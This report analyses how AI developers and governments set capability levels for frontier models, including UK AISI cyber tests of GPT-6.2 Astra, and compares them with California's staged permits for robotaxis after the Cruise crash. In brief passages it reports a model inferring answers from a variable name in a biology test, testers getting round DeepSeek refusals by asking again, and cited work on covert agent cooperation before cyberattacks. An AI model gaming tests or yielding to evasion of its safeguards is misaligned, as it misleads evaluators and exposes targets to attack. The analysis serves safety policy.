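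Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78¹² is about 0.05), so we can be fairly confident that the true success rate on this network is higher.

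The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because the network had no security team watching it and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. That was the right way to find the required level, since a thief or a successful jailbreaker would face no safeguards either, but it meant the test did not measure how well the safeguards work.

The test is most relevant to OpenAI's second condition, a complete attack from a general goal. AISI describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, which fits the Critical rating. The results appeared three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for a test with active defenders (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

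### Tests that run out

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its Zero Energy test to last "for a lot longer". AISI's previous tests had not lasted either. One was a 32-step attack on a company network, which The Decoder says would take human experts about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

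OpenAI has the same problem. It retired the two cyber tests it had used to identify High models because its models now do too well on them. One of the replacements, which involves working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, may soon be too easy as well. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems when given four attempts at each.

A saturated test can show that a model exceeds a low threshold, but not by how much. Levels also can't distinguish between models that have reached the top of the scale. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, and a model ten times as dangerous would also be rated Critical.

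Thresholds that models have not yet reached may not mean much. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for its new tests of Critical ability in biology, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, Astra scored 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.75. OpenAI accepts that such marks are difficult to set and expects to change its thresholds. It also retired an older biology test after some versions of the model inferred from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer.

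### Acting on suspicion or on proof

A developer that waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards will often add them too late, but adding them whenever it cannot rule out a danger will sometimes waste money. The better policy depends on how the harm from late safeguards compares with the money wasted on unnecessary ones.

Suppose that safeguards would cost $50 million in work and lost sales, and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.5 per cent (50 ÷ 2,000). A developer that added safeguards only when it was 95 per cent sure the model was dangerous would leave them out in almost every case where they were worth having. These figures are invented, but the harms these frameworks cover are so large that the break-even chance will usually be low.

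If a developer waits for proof that a model has reached a higher level, people may keep using the model under the old controls in the meantime. This is the main argument for acting when the developer cannot rule out that level, as Anthropic did in May 2025 and OpenAI did in August 2026. OpenAI took another 25 days to get proof. Had it waited, its staff would have spent most of August using the model under the old controls.

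Acting on suspicion has drawbacks too. Nobody can completely rule out an ability, so "ruling out" needs a cut-off, and neither company has published one as a probability. As models reach the top scores on existing tests, developers may be unable to rule out any ability in a new model. Every model would then get the same level, and nobody could use the levels to identify which models need the most care.

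Anthropic found that uncertainty about its own models' capabilities made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A competitor forced to accept restrictions will want better evidence than a developer who chooses them. Suspicion seems enough for a company to restrict its own model, but a government that wants to stop every company from training a certain kind of model will probably need stronger evidence.

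### Competitors who do not wait

Staged access works only while nobody else offers the same ability without restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and The Decoder points out that monitoring and user limits can't reliably protect such models because these safeguards depend on controlling access. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer a program, but testers got round this by asking again.

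AISI found that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. On that estimate, anyone could download a model with cyber ability like GPT-6 Astra's by about April 2027. The restrictions therefore give defenders perhaps half a year to find and fix their flaws.

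Competition can also change the safeguards that a threshold requires. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy did the same for Anthropic. Under version 3 of that policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly better and cost about the same.

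### What governments require

Most governments that regulate these frameworks let companies set the levels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may use several tiers, but the law does not set the thresholds. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

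New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's.

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most demanding requirements for the tiers themselves. For each major risk, a developer should normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It should also leave a safety margin and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. This resembles the system of tiers that Anthropic abandoned in February. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so regulators do not enforce its best-known safety policy.

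The American federal government has chosen early access to models over published tiers. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give it access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licence in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

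*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a framework for evaluating such models but did not publish it. Some test questions are kept secret for good reasons. But if the thresholds are secret too, developers cannot build towards them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike.

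OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public bodies that can evaluate models before release and for harmonised rules, which would also be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than several different sets.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, calls for federal agencies to set common hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous microbes. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The scheme would stop developers from choosing their own thresholds and make a level mean the same thing at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

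The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. A cyber test that a government wrote into such a scale in April 2026 could have been obsolete before the scale came out, whereas Ebola is about as dangerous now as it was when biologists first put it at biosafety level 4.

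## Raising and withdrawing permission for vehicles and robots

A regulator can allow a driverless car on a few streets, see what happens, and later add more streets or take the car off the road. A developer has less control over an AI model, because it cannot recall the model's weights once people have downloaded them.

When permission is granted in stages, the machine usually starts on a closed site. It then works in public, first with a person beside it who can take over and later with only a remote supervisor. If that goes well, the machine is allowed to cover a wider area and its operator is allowed to charge for the service. Each stage should produce the evidence needed to approve the next one while the possible harm is still limited.

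### California's stages

Companies in California need permission from two agencies to carry passengers in self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

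| Stage | What the company may do | What it records | What justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site | Test in conditions like those on its intended roads | Its own test results | The company reasonably judges the car safe for those roads |
| Human supervisor | Test on public roads with a trained driver in the seat | Miles, crashes, hard braking, and takeovers after a system failure | 50,000 miles and a safety case |
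| Remote supervisor | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | Also every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane | Another 50,000 miles and a safety case |
| Public deployment | Operate in the approved places, hours and conditions | Miles, crashes, failures and stuck cars | For a wider area, 25,000 more miles and an updated safety case |
| Paid service | Charge passengers, with permits from both agencies | Also quarterly reports to the CPUC | CPUC approval of each expansion |

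These mileages are for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each of the two testing stages, though the company can drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing allows members of the public to ride in a test car only if nobody pays. Remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave it.

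Fifty thousand miles of driving gives very little evidence about serious crashes. By Waymo's own comparison, average human drivers on the streets where it operates would have a crash causing a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A car 100 times as dangerous would still have about a one in three chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. With a safety driver on board, the record also depends partly on how well that person catches the car's mistakes.

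The California DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case. But it asks companies to describe the safety case and its evidence, not to submit all the evidence, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says could be "highly technical and voluminous". The department can bring in outside experts and ask for more. If it doesn't, its confidence rests largely on the company's own summary.

### How companies moved through them

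In December 2019, Waymo was the only one of 65 permit holders allowed to test without a driver, according to Streetsblog SF's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019). Hawkins's *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers* reports that the DMV later let both Waymo and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, carry passengers, but Cruise could do so without safety drivers while Waymo still needed them. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* gives the dates when both companies applied to charge for driverless rides.

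| Date | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | DMV permit for rides without a driver | DMV permit for rides with a safety driver |
| June 2022 | Paid driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco | Not yet allowed |
| December 2022 | Continues | Applies to charge for driverless rides |
| August 2023 | Paid rides across the city, day and night | The same |
| October 2023 | Suspended | Continues |
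| August 2026 | Closed as a robotaxi business | Cleared for paid driverless rides in 18 counties |

Other companies are at earlier stages. Nuro began testing its robotaxi with safety drivers in December 2025, and Uber employees started trying it in April 2026. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports that Nuro got its driverless testing permit in May. In August, Amazon's Zoox was still giving free rides in San Francisco, although it had started charging in Las Vegas.

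Tesla has avoided most of these requirements because its Bay Area "Robotaxi" has a person in the driver's seat and the company holds the same kind of permit as a limousine firm. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026) points out that Tesla therefore does not have to file the safety reports that the CPUC requires from Waymo and Zoox. That is reasonable if the person is really driving, but it means a company can keep a system at the human-supervisor stage for years without producing the public evidence that stage is supposed to provide. The DMV can now use demonstrations and news reports, as well as the company's own description, to decide whether a car counts as autonomous.

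### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had trouble with the internet connection, and that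 they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The suspension moved Cruise down to a lower stage, where it could still test with safety drivers. Waymo kept its permits because they depended on Waymo's own cars and conduct. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

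Cruise had passed every stage. It had tested its cars on public roads, bought insurance, written a plan for the emergency services and described how its cars would stop safely. Nobody had required it to show that a car would stay still with a person underneath. Moving out of the traffic lanes, the usual safe response, made things worse. Even the current rules ask companies to explain how a failing car would do this where practicable.

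The permitting process had not tested the company's candour either. A regulator that relies on a company's reports is assessing the company as well as its cars. If the company leaves something out, the regulator has reason to doubt the rest of its evidence, including evidence about parts of the car that work properly.

The 2026 rules deal with some of this by requiring a safety case to describe how the company responds after a crash, analyses it and passes on information. But this still only describes a process. It would be better to test what the car does in a set of awkward crashes, using dummies, before anyone removes the safety driver.

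### What the fleets' records show

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record in the United States. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet of roughly 3,000 vehicles has completed more than 20 million trips. By June 2026 Waymo had recorded about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A count this small could partly reflect luck. The long-run average over that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85 per cent below the human figure.

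The injury rate for human drivers includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi mostly replaces a sober professional in a fairly new car, who would probably have a lower injury rate. Waymo also produces the comparison itself, and injury figures leave out other problems, such as a car that blocks a fire engine.

The result is not evidence that Zoox, Nuro or Tesla is equally safe, since none of them has a driverless record of that size. It is also weak evidence about Waymo's safety in its newest areas, which contributed few of the miles.

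### The UN regulation

Many countries outside the United States follow UN vehicle rules, under which an authority approves a type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping at Level 3 since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in general and sent it on for a vote scheduled for that June.

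The draft combines a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use. California's approach is similar, but it also requires companies to earn permission for each new area. Type approval establishes whether a kind of car is fit for sale, but a city may still want to know whether the car can cope with its trams.

### Why an achieved level runs out

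All this evidence describes the car, its software and its surroundings at the time of testing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a claim about a robot can stop being valid after a change in its hardware, calibration, communications or tools, or in how the people around it behave.

Sometimes the change is gradual. Suppose the shop robot's sensor can detect a person two metres away, and the robot needs one metre to stop. If dirt and wear reduce the sensor's range by 5 per cent a month, the range falls below one metre in the fourteenth month. Nothing has visibly broken, and the robot may still be stacking boxes as well as ever.

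Software updates cause a different problem. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 4 million miles a week with Waymo's safety record, and an update makes the cars ten times as dangerous. They would then have a serious crash about every nine million miles, or roughly every two weeks. The company might need a month or more to be fairly sure that the crashes weren't bad luck. Releasing the update to a few cars first would limit the harm, but crash evidence would also accumulate more slowly, so the company needs other warning signs.

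A rise in risk can be easier to detect from near misses than from injuries, because near misses are more frequent. If there are about 50 near misses for every injury, a robot that causes one injury a year has about 50 near misses a year. If its risk doubles, a second injury would be weak evidence of the change, but a rise from 50 near misses to 100 would be hard to overlook.

Decisions to raise or withdraw permission depend on somebody recording failures. California used to require test companies to report every time a driver switched off the automated system. The DMV dropped this requirement because many of the reports were of routine or precautionary takeovers, which told it little about safety. It now asks for reports of takeovers that follow a system failure, and of hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. The new reports are probably more useful, but the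 speed cut-off excludes hard braking on most of San Francisco's streets. Hard-braking reports also miss cases where a car doesn't brake because it never noticed a cyclist. The regular reports for deployed cars don't include hard braking.

### How much to test again

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful and would discourage companies from fixing faults. A safety case helps because it shows which claims depend on the part that changed.

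| Change to the shop robot | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new camera of the same model | Its calibration and whether the robot detects people |
| Crates of 15 kg instead of 10 kg | Grip, stopping distance and the harm from a dropped crate |
| A tool that cuts open boxes | The list of hazards, then every safeguard that the blade affects |
| A new version of the learned model | The complete set of tests, because the change could affect any behaviour |
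| A remote supervisor instead of an employee in the aisle | Every claim that assumed someone nearby could step in |
| Saturday afternoons instead of nights | The whole claim |

Targeted tests are enough when engineers can say which claims a change affects and why the others still hold. The whole claim needs to be reassessed when the change introduces new hazards, exposes different people or changes who takes over control. Changes to a learned model are harder to assess. An engineer can often trace the effects of a new bolt, but a little extra training may make a network better at handling pushchairs and worse at noticing wheelchairs.

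California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment lists seven changes that need a new application:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours

For ordinary cars, each application needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. A company must apply to start operating an hour earlier, but software updates are not on the list of changes that require an application, so it could replace the network that does the driving without one. However, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company adds automated functions that it never disclosed.

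Requiring approval for software updates would delay safety fixes, which the rules expect companies to make. Still, the DMV could require a short notice of each major update, covering what changed, what the company retested and how many cars will get it first. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that companies have to file a paid permit update for things like new licence plates. That complaint is reasonable, and the DMV would learn more from notices about software.

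### Why levels rise more easily than they fall

A company has to produce evidence to get a higher level, but the regulator usually has to produce evidence to lower it. Before suspending a deployment permit, the DMV must normally give 30 days' notice and a reason, such as an unreasonable risk of injury. It can suspend the permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and the company can then get a hearing within 21 days. These rules protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they also mean that a car already on the road can stay there despite doubts that would have kept a new car from being approved.

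Companies have reason to resist a downgrade because it loses them fares, worries investors and may help a competitor. A person who reports a near miss may get the fleet grounded. Regulators also have reason to hesitate, since passengers may depend on the service and the company may sue or leave. In 2019, the DMV said it was writing rules for delivery vehicles partly because companies were having to test in other states.

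Regulators can act more easily when smaller penalties are available. An official who is unsure whether to shut down a company may be willing to keep its cars off the road in heavy rain. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The new rules explicitly allow the department to reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or to require safety drivers again.

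Expiry dates on deployment permits would help as well. California's testing permits last two years, but its deployment permits, which expose the most people to risk, last until the DMV withdraws them or the company gives them up. Regular reports make up for some of this, but a renewal would oblige the company to show that its old evidence still holds.

An injury-free record is weak evidence that a robot is safe. If the shop robot works two hours a night for six months without hurting anyone, it has worked about 360 hours, which by the 3/*n* rule rules out only an injury rate above about one in 120 hours. If no employee came near it, the record provides almost no evidence about safety around people. The retailer should log how often people were nearby as well as how long the robot was switched on.

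It could also agree on the downgrade rules before the trial starts. For example, the robot might return to working with an employee in the aisle after two unexplained contacts with a person in a month. The manager would then not have to decide during the Christmas rush whether two contacts were serious.

### Humanoids and delivery robots

Humanoids seem to have no public sequence of permits like California's, and companies and their customers mostly decide for themselves when a robot moves to the next stage. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse by November 2025, but it was still at the first stage, working in an area separated from people. That record shows that Digit can do the job, but not how it would behave with a worker beside it. The panel that Li and colleagues describe wanted companies to treat readiness for deployment as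 a separate milestone from a successful prototype.

The DMV's stages do not cover delivery robots that use pavements, so cities often set the conditions. In 2025 Chicago let Coco and Serve Robotics operate in some neighbourhoods under a temporary pilot. Unlike California's deployment permit, a pilot has the advantage of ending unless the city extends it. The city still needs to collect evidence for that decision, including complaints from wheelchair users who had to move out of a robot's way.

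Beijing has started by keeping records on humanoid robots. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that tracks each robot from development to recycling, with a planned 29-character identity code for every humanoid. The code does not give a robot permission to do anything, but if one batch has a faulty joint, an authority with good records could take only that batch out of service.
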